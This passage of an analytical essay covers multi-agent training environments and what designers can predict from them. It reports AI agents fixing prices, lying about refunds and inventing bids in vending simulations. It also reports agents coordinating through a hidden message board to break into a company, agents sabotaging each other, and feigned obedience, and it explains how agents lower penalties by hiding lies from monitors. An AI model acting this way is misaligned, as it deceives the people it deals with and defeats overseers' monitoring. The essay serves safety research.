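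Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of passing only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. An expected reward of 0 is therefore possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A small environment with short episodes can pose a very large problem. Revealing the positions takes 4 log₂ n steps, which is only 40 for a grid 1,024 squares wide, but the agents' policies must cover more than a million squares.

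*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the agents' lack of a common belief about the state of the world. A channel that makes every observation public turns the team back into something like a single agent. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding direct or indirect communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they examined. The two claims are probably compatible, because agents that communicate may still share far less than all their observations.

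Hide-and-seek has the features that make the general problem hard. The hiders share a reward, see only what is in front of them, and cannot send messages. If the seekers' policy is fixed, the seekers become part of the environment, and the hiders' task is a case of the general team problem.

The theorem doesn't show that hide-and-seek is hard to predict, because it describes how much harder the worst cases get as problems grow, and one world of one size may be easy. For example, in a tiling puzzle where every tile fits next to every other, the agents can always name the same tile. Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of team problems that are easier than the general case, including some that their algorithms solve optimally in polynomial time. Some of these classes require that agents do not affect each other's part of the world. Hide-and-seek breaks this condition whenever an agent moves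 a box, but that alone does not make it a worst case.

The theorem is also about finding the best plan, whereas the designers want to know what a learning algorithm will find. Learning agents do not have to solve the planning problem, and nobody claims that the hiders play optimally. Predicting the result of training never takes more computation than the training itself, since a copy of the run would give the answer. Running a copy may be impractical, but the computation required is nowhere near doubly exponential. The team also predicted forts without solving any planning problem. The theorem rules out a general method that finds the best joint policy for every environment, but it leaves open how much a designer can foresee in a particular one.

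### What a closed world rules out

Predicting which behaviours will appear may require training, but ruling some out often doesn't. A simulator computes the next state only from the current state and the agents' actions. This bounds the strategy space in hide-and-seek and rules out any equivalent of the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals. Unlike a forecast, such an exclusion holds for every learner and any amount of training.

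But the environment still allows a vast number of behaviours. Ignoring movement, a hider can grab or not grab and lock or not lock at each of the 240 steps of an episode, so a single agent has 4²⁴⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁴⁴, possible sequences of choices. Knowing that its behaviour will be one of these sequences rules out almost none of the strategies that the rules permit.

Designers can also misjudge what a rule excludes, because leaving out an action prevents an effect only if no combination of the other actions can produce it. The hiders have no action for sending messages, but one hider could in principle signal to another by where it leaves a box. To exclude communication, the designers would have to show that no agent can affect what another sees, which is impossible in a game about hiding behind boxes.

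### Generators and their parameters

Some researchers have tried to make the world less limited by having a program generate environments during training. Dennis, Jaques and their co-authors gave this approach its formal definition, called *unsupervised environment design*, in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The developer supplies an unfinished environment

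M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

in which A is the set of actions, O the observations, S the states, T the rule for the next state, I the rule for what the agent observes, R the reward and γ the discount factor. What makes it unfinished is Θ, a set of free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze. A generator looks at the agent's current policy and chooses a probability distribution over settings of Θ. Each setting gives one complete environment.

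The simplest generator chooses settings at random, as OpenAI did with the layouts in hide-and-seek. In a maze, random blocks rarely form interesting walls. A generator that tries to minimise the agent's reward has the opposite problem, since it can simply wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues propose a method called PAIRED, which trains a second agent alongside the first and rewards the generator for the difference

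U(second agent) − U(first agent)

where U is the total discounted reward in the same environment. If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero and so does the generator. It gains only from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot. As the first agent improves, the generator has to find harder ones. Agents trained this way learned more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained with the two simpler methods.

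The generator can only choose settings of Θ, so it can only produce environments within the family the designer defined. The formula has one set of actions and one set of observations, and the generator can't change either. If Θ holds the positions of obstacles and A holds only movements, no sequence of mazes will teach an agent to pick up an obstacle and carry it.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in POET, a system intended to keep inventing challenges forever. POET maintains a population of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker that trains on it. It regularly creates new courses by making small random changes to those whose walkers are doing well, discards any that are too easy or too hard, and keeps the most novel of the rest. It also tests whether walkers trained on other courses do better on a course than its current walker.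 In the original version, a few hand-picked parameters described each course, including the height of stumps, the width of gaps and the roughness of the ground. Wang and colleagues write that innovation "will eventually grind to a halt if the domain itself is limited".

Two of the changes in Enhanced POET affect this limit. First, a type of neural network that turns coordinates into shapes now generates the ground, which allows far more intricate terrain than stumps and gaps. Second, novelty is measured differently. The old measure compared courses by the same hand-picked parameters used to generate them, so a course could count as new only in ways the designers had thought to measure. The new measure compares how the walkers rank on each course. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first where there are high stumps to step over.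 A course that reverses the ranking counts as a new kind of challenge, whatever it looks like.

Both changes widened the range of courses, possibly beyond what the designers could have imagined. This greatly expanded what the agents can learn, but the environment still limits it. The agents are still two-legged walkers crossing terrain, and no course will teach them to trade or build.

More recent generators vary the task as well as the map. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert et al., 2025), the maps contain balls, squares, keys and doors in six colours, and a task is a chain of instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When the generator started from single rooms with one object and one instruction, and altered maps and tasks step by step, the agents became about as capable as those trained on complicated random problems from the beginning.

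An agent can be told to go to a ball, square, key or door. The instruction may also give the object's colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked, which makes 49 possible targets. Five such instructions in a row make 49⁵, or about 282 million, different sequences, but all of them involve only going to these four kinds of object.

Much of the research is about choosing better environments within such limits. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rates each environment by how much training on it changes the agent's policy, and reports better results than earlier methods on two standard test worlds. It still defines an environment as one setting of a given set of free parameters, so its method finds the more useful settings sooner but does not create new ones.

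### Generators that write code

The definition of unsupervised environment design allows Θ to be the set of all programs up to a certain length, rather than a short list of numbers, with T running whichever program the generator picks. The generator could then produce objects, physical rules and rewards that no person had listed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues name Eureka and OMNI-EPIC as methods that use language models to write code for this sort of purpose.

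Writing environments as code removes the fixed list of features, but other limits can remain. A generated world usually runs on an existing physics simulator and inherits its rules. The agent's network has fixed inputs and outputs, so a new object is useful only if the agent can perceive it and act on it through them. The generated worlds also have to be tested to select which ones are worth training on, and the test can reject a useful world if it fails to detect what makes that world useful. The language model will also tend to write programs like those it has seen before.

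These limits are much wider than a range of stump heights. The designer of the original POET could list everything a course might contain, but nobody can list every program a language model might write. So a code-writing generator may still confine the agents in principle while making it much harder for the designer to know what the limits are.

It also weakens the description-length argument, because the environment term, K(E), now has to cover the language model, including whatever its weights contain from a large body of text. The final policy still follows from the code, the weights and the seed, but a bound of gigabytes excludes very little. Much of the information counted in that bound also comes from people who did not know they were contributing to a training environment.

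### Three positions on implicit specification

The strong position is that designers specify everything their agents learn, because the policy follows from the designers' choices. The description-length argument supports this position, which doesn't require any hidden intention behind the ramps. But those choices have to include the learning algorithm, the seed and the length of training, so the claim is no longer about the environment alone. The position also implies that the rules of chess specify perfect play. "Specified" in this sense doesn't imply that anyone knew or wanted the result, and it doesn't help a designer predict what will happen.

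On a moderate view, an environment rules some behaviours out, makes others likely and leaves the rest open. This view fits the experiments best: without random walls, hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages, and without hunger, farmers stopped trading. But it is hard to say in advance which behaviours are likely. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished training runs, and the designers' own predictions failed for box surfing and for the fort around the food. A moderate who explains each result afterwards by pointing to a feature of the environment could have explained the opposite result just as easily. People who hold this view need to make predictions that could turn out wrong, and to make them for a particular learner, since a better learner may find behaviours that the last one missed.

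Sceptics reject the word "specification" because an engineer can read a specification and check whether a product meets it, whereas nobody could have predicted box surfing by reading the code of hide-and-seek. In their view, the designers set up a search and learned from its results what they had built. Sceptics are right that designers can control the rules without knowing their consequences, but some consequences can be predicted from the rules. Agents without ramps never use ramps, however long they train, and the team expected agents to build forts. Sceptics must also grant that changing the environment changes what agents learn in ways that other people can reproduce, even when no one predicted the direction of the change.

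## Can designers steer what emerges by changing the environment?

If an environment works as a specification, designers should be able to change its objects, its rules or the other agents in it and get different behaviour, including behaviour that is hard to reward directly. One researcher proposed this in 2020 as a way to make agents developed in simulated worlds safer. AI companies now have some experience of it with language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In the best-documented case, a company changed the behaviour it intended to change, but other behaviour changed too.

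### Goals that no reward describes

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that if autocurricula ever produce generally intelligent agents, the reward will not directly encourage their most interesting behaviour. He imagines agents that compete for food in a virtual world. To gather more, they might form theories of the world's physics, invent ways to communicate, or build coalitions. Researchers would care far more about these skills than about the food, but because the skills would be hard to recognise and reward, they would keep a simple reward and rely on competition to produce the skills.

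It is hard to keep agents trained in simulation safe by penalising bad behaviour, because it is often unclear what counts as bad in a simulated world. For example, taking a rival's virtual food could be theft or good play. Ngo therefore thinks designers should focus on the motivations agents will keep after they leave the simulation.

He compares this training to human evolution, which gave people abstract thought, long memories and an understanding of other minds. These abilities let a person learn a modern job in a few years. Likewise, after long training in a simulation, an agent might need only a little extra training, called fine-tuning, to do real work. But brief fine-tuning is unlikely to replace a motivation that earlier training reinforced for much longer.

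Ngo's example is an agent that has learned to amass resources and then trains to be a chief executive, where it should not hoard anything for itself. The agent could give up the goal of amassing resources, or it could work out that the best way to achieve it is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo considers the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference.

He proposes putting instructions from people into the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often oppose what the agents already want, so that only obedience reliably earns the reward. For example, an agent that hoards food might be told to give it away. The instructions need not resemble anything people would want in reality.

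Ngo also suggests changing the structure of the world so that agents learn obedience more easily. For example, designers could make some agents strong and others far-sighted. Suppose food is hidden under one of ten boulders. Only the far-sighted agents can see which one, and only the strong agents can lift it. A strong agent that guesses finds the food on the first try 10% of the time, while one that follows an honest instruction always finds it. Following instructions is then useful even without a reward for obedience, just as ramps were useful to seekers without a reward for climbing.

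This works only if the far-sighted agents gain by being honest. If they compete with the strong agents for the same food, they may point to the wrong boulder, and the strong agents will learn to ignore them. So the designers also have to decide how the agents share the food. Ngo calls the techniques in his series *Shaping safer goals* "speculative brainstorming" and is not confident in any of them.

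### Obedience for another reason

One commenter on Ngo's essay objected by applying the chief-executive example to the proposal itself. If agents learn to protect themselves and gather resources before they learn to follow instructions, they may follow instructions only because doing so serves those earlier goals. The commenter doesn't think this problem is unique to Ngo's proposal and regards it as a case of the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to adopt the goal its training was meant to teach.

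Ngo agreed that the concern remained but replied that timing could make a large difference. Training agents to follow instructions might begin 20% of the way through their education, while training them as chief executives might begin at 99%. Designers can also choose instructions that oppose the agents' existing motivations, which is much harder when the task is running a company.

The second part of his reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose that giving away food costs a hoarder v and that refusing brings a penalty p. A hoarder that plans ahead will obey whenever

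p > v

and so will an agent that simply wants to obey. The large penalties that Ngo recommends therefore make the two kinds of agent behave alike, and the training has no reason to favour one over the other. They would come apart only where the agent expects no penalty, which may not happen until after training.

Another commenter pointed out that agents who obey because they fear death in the simulation may lose that fear once they leave it. The same commenter worried that if the program measures obedience to "jump" by time spent off the ground, agents may learn to jump off cliffs or climb trees. If all agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can also gain by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". The others may then learn to distrust any instruction that lacks the exact format of the human ones, and so learn to recognise a format rather than to obey people.

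In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021), Ngo suggests that competition with other people may have driven the evolution of human deception and hunger for power. One commenter replied that honesty arose in the same way. Another answered that honesty evolved under conditions that favoured cooperation, such as kinship, and that these conditions are fragile. The inclusive fitness experiment described earlier fits the second reply, since its agents cooperated only when the designers included a relative's payoff in each agent's reward. Training agents together can encourage either honesty or deception, depending on how the designers set the payoffs.

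### Claude runs a vending machine

Unlike the agents Ngo imagined, language-model agents first learn from a vast amount of text, and developers then train them on tasks. By Ngo's reasoning, task training that comes so late should have little effect on motivations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported a case in which such training clearly affected behaviour.

The case involves Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, manage stock and set prices. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run rival machines and can message each other.

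Several Claude models did this dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the training of Opus 4.7 had focused on business skills and on robustness against agents that try to cheat or exploit the model. Anthropic writes that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and that it removed the training for Opus 4.8.

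The new model did not show the same misbehaviour, but it made less money. With the most reasoning allowed, its final balance was $2,992, 73% less than Opus 4.7's $10,937. At the setting below that, it finished with $5,787, 27% less than Opus 4.7's $7,971. Anthropic attributes the weaker results to the model falling for scams more easily and negotiating less well with other agents.

Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In both cases, the removed training had been meant to teach the skill that disappeared.

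Some of the lost income has another explanation. Opus 4.8 left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. At the highest setting, it used about five times as much text for reasoning as at the lower one, so it reached the limit of its working memory more often and had to condense its notes. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. The 27% drop therefore probably reflects the effect of removing the training better than the 73% drop does, though other changes to the model may have affected both.

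### An ablation with several changes at once

The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 resembles the hide-and-seek ablations, because Anthropic removed part of the training and the behaviour changed. But OpenAI's researchers could retrain the same kind of agent with one difference, while Opus 4.8 is a new release that may differ from Opus 4.7 in many ways. Anthropic also removed the business training and the adversarial training together, so the result can't show which contributed more to the dishonesty.

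Opus 4.8 also did better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's other alignment measures, many of which have nothing to do with business. The removed training may have made Opus 4.7 less honest in general. Or some other change may have made Opus 4.8 more honest, in which case it might have behaved better in the vending test even with that training. Anthropic writes that it "discovered" the effect, which suggests that it compared versions internally, but it gives no figures for such a comparison.

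Models can also sometimes recognise a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 told real tasks from synthetic copies with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's report, gives this as one reason to doubt the report's reassuring conclusions about alignment. But awareness could also make conduct worse in the vending simulation. Andon Labs notes that the model can justify price-fixing if it believes that no real people are affected.

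Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run it joined an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they charged less than the agreed price.

When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, its written reasoning seemed to concern possible consequences for itself. It turned down one cartel on the grounds that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for similar refusals. Opus 4.8's reasoning is close to what the commenter on Ngo's essay predicted of an agent that behaves well for the sake of something else. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts as it does, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

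Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that its safeguards close this gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, an independent commentary, suggests that the removed training was the likely reason for the greater vulnerability. A model with less practice against adversaries would plausibly be easier to trick in other settings, but this is an untested inference.

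### Dishonesty with and without profit

The next Claude models make it harder to attribute the dishonesty to one block of training. Andon Labs reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) that deception had returned in Claude Fable 5. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

In five arena runs where Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to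 collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

In August, Vending Times (2026) reported on a contest between Claude Opus 5 and two models from other companies. Opus 5 earned the most, with an average balance of $11,182. It also broke the most agreements, 11, compared with two and one for its rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented bids from suppliers.

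| Model | Business result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Cartels and deception |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Price-fixing, less often than before |
| Fable 5 | Less than Opus 4.7 | Cartels and deception |
| Opus 5 | $11,182, in a contest with two rivals | Invented bids and broken agreements |

In three of the four models, profits and lies rose and fell together, as we would expect if the same training had produced both. But Fable 5 was dishonest and still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting, and it even finished behind Opus 4.8 in the arena. So a model can learn to deceive without learning to run a business well. Anthropic needs training that improves business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical, and wrote when it released Opus 4.8 that it was working on this. The results don't show whether it is possible.

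### Agents that took direction from each other

Adversarial training may have made Claude too ready to exploit other agents. OpenAI has described nearly the opposite problem, in which agents were too ready to go along with others.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation.

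Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes the case as OpenAI's researchers presented it at a security conference in August. The agents had coordinated through a hidden message board and begun to call themselves a "swarm". One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI believes that subagent training played an important part. In this training, an orchestrator agent divides a large task into pieces and assigns them to subagents, which learn to do what they are told.

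Such training could also teach subagents to obey any agent, not only their orchestrator. If every message a subagent receives during training comes from its orchestrator, "do what my orchestrator asks" and "do what other agents ask" lead to the same actions and earn the same reward, so the training cannot favour the narrower rule. The two rules lead to different actions only when an agent with no authority sends a message. This is an inference from how the training works, not a finding about these agents.

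The evidence from August supports part of OpenAI's explanation. The agents cited their peers as a reason to continue and used methods that others had shared. This shows that they influenced each other, but not that subagent training made them easy to influence. Anderson also notes that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were ready to misbehave anyway.

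The test conditions matter too. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The score also gave agents a reason to look for shortcuts, and Anderson describes their goal as getting the answers to the test.

Researchers could test OpenAI's explanation directly by putting two versions of a model, one with subagent training and one without, in a sealed environment. They would show a message from an unauthorised peer to randomly chosen agents of each version. Random selection would rule out the possibility that behaviour differed because agents that were already cheating found the message first. If the message changed the behaviour of the version with subagent training much more than that of the other, OpenAI's explanation would be far stronger.

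The UK AI Security Institute reported that separate instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs through public code repositories. Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. If Mythos 5 had no such training, subagent training would look like a weaker explanation for the coordination. Anderson would find that more worrying, because it would suggest that agents learn to coordinate whenever doing so helps them get a reward.

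The case also shows how hard it is to remove an affordance. OpenAI cleared the original message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set it up again. Leaving out a chat function is not enough to isolate agents, because they may be able to signal through other parts of the environment, as the hiders could in principle do with the position of a box.

### Correcting one behaviour and getting another

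OpenAI could try to correct this deference by adding unauthorised messages to the training and rewarding agents that ignore them. But that is a form of training against adversarial agents, which Anthropic removed because it seemed to contribute to dishonesty. Scammers then had more success. Designers who try to reduce either deference or dishonesty may therefore increase the other.

An agent could in principle avoid these faults together, refusing a scam without lying to the scammer and following its orchestrator without following everyone else. To learn this, it would need training situations that separate these behaviours, such as a negotiation that an honest agent can win or a peer whose request it should politely turn down. If agents meet adversaries only in contests that reward lying, they will tend to learn deception along with self-defence.

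Anderson sets out similar trade-offs for three kinds of multi-agent training:

| Training | What developers want | Side effects that Anderson reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work together under an orchestrator | Large tasks that many agents can share | Deference to other agents' goals, and messages that people find hard to read |
| Agents earn rewards for their own contribution to shared work | Effort from every agent | Free-riding, false claims of credit and hidden work |
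| Agents compete | Bargaining skill and resistance to exploitation | Lies, attempts to gain power and unwillingness to accept correction |

The first and third rows are based on incidents, while the second is mostly a forecast. Agents can also clash over small differences in their instructions. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents in one codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop each other, and some escalated to sabotage.

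A developer might add a second model that looks for bad conduct and penalises it. Anderson warns that this won't solve the problem as long as the conduct still earns a high reward. If a lie gains b, the penalty for getting caught is p, and the chance of getting caught is d, lying pays when

b > dp

Suppose, for illustration, that lying earns the agent a reward b of 10, the penalty p for a detected lie is 50, and the chance of detection d is 30%. The expected penalty is 15, so the agent does better by being honest. If it learns to lie more subtly and d falls to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 5 and the agent does better by lying. The agent can therefore reduce its expected penalty either by lying less, as the designers want, or by hiding its lies better, which they don't want.

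Fable 5 may be an example. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than on how much harm it would do, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

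### Choosing environments by watching agents

Developers now train agents on large collections of environments, so they also have to decide which ones to combine. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, studied this choice using 200 environments for agents that work with both images and text. As they added more types of environment while keeping total computation fixed, performance rose at some points and fell at others.

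They then built an image version and a text-only version of the same environments. For each version, they compared one model trained on all the environments with separate models trained on one environment each. Training on the mixture lowered the average score from 70.4 to 69.5 with text and from 48.4 to 43.2 with images, even though the tasks and rules were the same. The way agents perceive an environment can therefore affect how well training on it combines with training on others.

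Zhu and colleagues measure conflicts between environments by comparing gradients, the directions in which each one would change the model's weights. For environments i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, they calculate

max(0, −cos(gᵢ, gⱼ))

This is 0 when the two directions agree or have nothing to do with each other, and 1 when they are exactly opposite. To choose a training set, they repeatedly add the environment with the largest value of

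λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × overlap − λ₃ × conflict

where the three λs are weights that the researchers set.

To find the abilities, the researchers recorded 40 attempts at each environment, half by a weaker model and half by a stronger one, rather than relying on the environment's description. A third model then broke these attempts down into skills such as identifying a target's position. This produced 72 core abilities across the 200 environments, and 30 environments were enough to cover them all. Training on these 30 could give better results than training on all 200.

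In effect, Zhu and colleagues find out what an environment requires by letting agents try it. This takes much less compute than a full training run and is more informative than the designer's intentions, but it shows only what those two models do. A stronger agent may find a different strategy in the same environment, as the seekers in hide-and-seek did when they began to ride boxes.

*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* also relies on observation, but during training. Its method trains a team in the strategy game StarCraft, records videos of the team playing, and gives them to a model that can interpret video. The model then recommends the next task from a fixed set, a step that takes about 1% of the training time.

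In one example, a team gained a clear advantage in numbers but panicked and lost to the last remaining enemy. Its win rate was 0%, so results alone would have shown no progress. The video model kept the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Overall, the method produced better curricula than score-based methods did, and better curricula than the same model did without the videos.

Both methods use behaviour to decide what will improve performance. Developers could use the same approach to look for dishonesty, for example by having a model read an agent's emails in a business simulation before adding the simulation to training. The reviewing model would miss some kinds of dishonesty. If developers also penalised agents based on its verdicts, the agents would have a reason to hide their lies from it.

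### Direction, form or neither

Designers of language-model agents can sometimes predict the direction of a change (whether a behaviour will become more or less common), as distinct from its form (what the behaviour will look like). Anthropic expected less dishonesty without the business and adversarial training, and Opus 4.8 was less dishonest. The model also fell for more scams, which was a foreseeable result of less practice against cheats, whether or not anyone at Anthropic predicted it.

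The specific form that behavior will take is harder to predict. Knowing that Opus 4.8 would be more honest was not enough to predict that it would stop lying about refunds but continue fixing prices. Anderson writes that none of the recent multi-agent incidents was "unanticipated", because earlier papers had warned that groups of agents might collude. But that warning is about as specific as predicting that the hiders will somehow keep the seekers away from the food. OpenAI could not have used it to predict which agents would coordinate, through what channel, or against whom.

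When developers combine many environments, they may not be able to predict even the direction of the effect. Zhu and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of environment types and performance, and they measured only how well agents did their tasks. Side effects on honesty are even easier to miss, because someone has to test for them. Vending-Bench scores a model only by the money in its account. Opus 4.7 did better by that measure, and people discovered its lies by reading what it had written to its customers and competitors.

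## What follows for the claim that purpose-built AI services stay bounded?

Anthropic meant to teach Claude business skills and apparently also taught it to lie. Side effects like this are a problem for one well-known plan for safe AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many separate AI services, each built for its own task, could do everything people want from advanced AI.

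### Drexler's argument

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk was about a hypothetical single agent that improves itself, surpasses people at almost everything and pursues its own goals. Drexler replies that people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and that a different system can perform each one. Developing new systems is also a task, and if services perform it, the collection can grow to meet almost any need without any single service doing everything.

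Translation is one of his main examples. The system receives a text and returns a translation, which completes the task. Translating well may require a lot of knowledge about history, chemistry or engineering, but it doesn't require plans about the future of the world. The system also doesn't have to learn while in use. Its developers can train it with huge amounts of data and computing power, then release a fixed product that they have tested thoroughly.

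Drexler also argues that strong optimisation narrows a system. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Suppose a skill adds b to a service's score and uses c in memory and computing time, and the developer gives costs a weight of λ. Optimisation then keeps the skill only if

b > λc

For a skill that doesn't help with the task, b is zero, so any cost is enough to exclude it. Drexler makes this argument in words, and the inequality simplifies it. He adds that developers can shape the system by weighting computing above its real price.

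Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* is more about motives than skills. Developers select AI models for task performance, whereas evolution selected animals for survival, which leads people to expect that any intelligent system will want to survive. Drexler accepts that a system with an unbounded goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with almost any such goal. But he thinks these drives depend on "design choices and task structures" and don't inevitably come with high capability. A service that has to finish a job on time and within budget, for example, does better by using fewer resources.

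Together, the two works make roughly this argument:

1. Developers build each service for a stated task, with limits on its scope, time and resources.
2. Training rewards the service for performing the task and penalises it for using resources.
3. Training therefore excludes abilities far from the task, and developers can tell from the task and the training which abilities the service will lack. *(This premise needs environment design to be a readable specification.)*
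4. A service that lacks the necessary abilities, information or resources cannot do serious harm outside its task.
5. A bounded task gives a service no reason to gather resources or protect itself.
6. Between them, such services can perform nearly any task that people want done.

If all six premises are true, people can have very capable AI made of parts that stay within their purpose.

A developer can find a service's time limit by reading its design, but to know which abilities the service lacks, the developer has to predict what training will leave out. OpenAI's researchers got this kind of prediction wrong about box surfing. Drexler is confident partly because a system can't reveal information it never received. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics without language. He accepts that the edges of a system's competence may be fuzzy but expects abilities far from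 its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent".

### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

Hide-and-seek provides some evidence for this premise. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* tested what the agents had learned in general by giving them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions. For each task, the researchers reset the last layer of each agent's network and trained the network further. They compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and agents that had previously trained on novelty rewards.

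| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and say how many went left and right | Slightly worse than agents trained on novelty |
| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box in a world with six rooms, then return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both other groups |
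| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents that started from random weights, but slower to learn |

Experience building forts didn't help the agents build the shelter. The researchers suspect that where the agents did better, they were reusing ways of representing the world rather than skills. When the researchers tested versions of the agents from each of the six stages, results on the navigation tasks improved over the course of training, which suggests better memory, but results on the building tasks were unrelated to how far the agents had progressed.

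This is what Drexler would expect, since hard competition at one task produced skills of little use elsewhere. However, each agent was a small network of 1.6 million parameters that had only played one game. OpenAI's researchers thought that skills might become more general as environments became more diverse and agents had to use them in more contexts. The 2019 agents' skills may have been narrow because the agents had experienced so little, whereas developers now train language models on vast collections of text and many kinds of task.

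### Leaving knowledge out

Filtering the training data tests Drexler's point about information more directly. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology texts that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

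The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after the main training.

The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Drexler's principle accounts for this because it covers what a system receives in use as well as in training. A developer who filters the training data but gives the service a web browser therefore keeps only part of the protection.

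Filtering is also easier for facts than for skills. A recipe for a pathogen appears in certain documents, which developers can remove. Finding a security flaw in a program mostly requires understanding what the code will do with unexpected input, and a model needs that same understanding to program well.

### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it chose not to make generally available because it was so good at attacking software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.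 The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found the model to be a step up from earlier ones.

Anthropic describes these abilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Its red team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that every other leading developer is pursuing the same general improvements, so criminals may soon have similar models.

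Anthropic's statement is the developer's own explanation, and the company has not published an ablation comparing Mythos Preview with a version trained without any security-related material. A model can also get practice at security without explicit training, since ordinary coding work includes many bugs that are also vulnerabilities. Still, the explanation is plausible because finding a flaw to fix it takes much of the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

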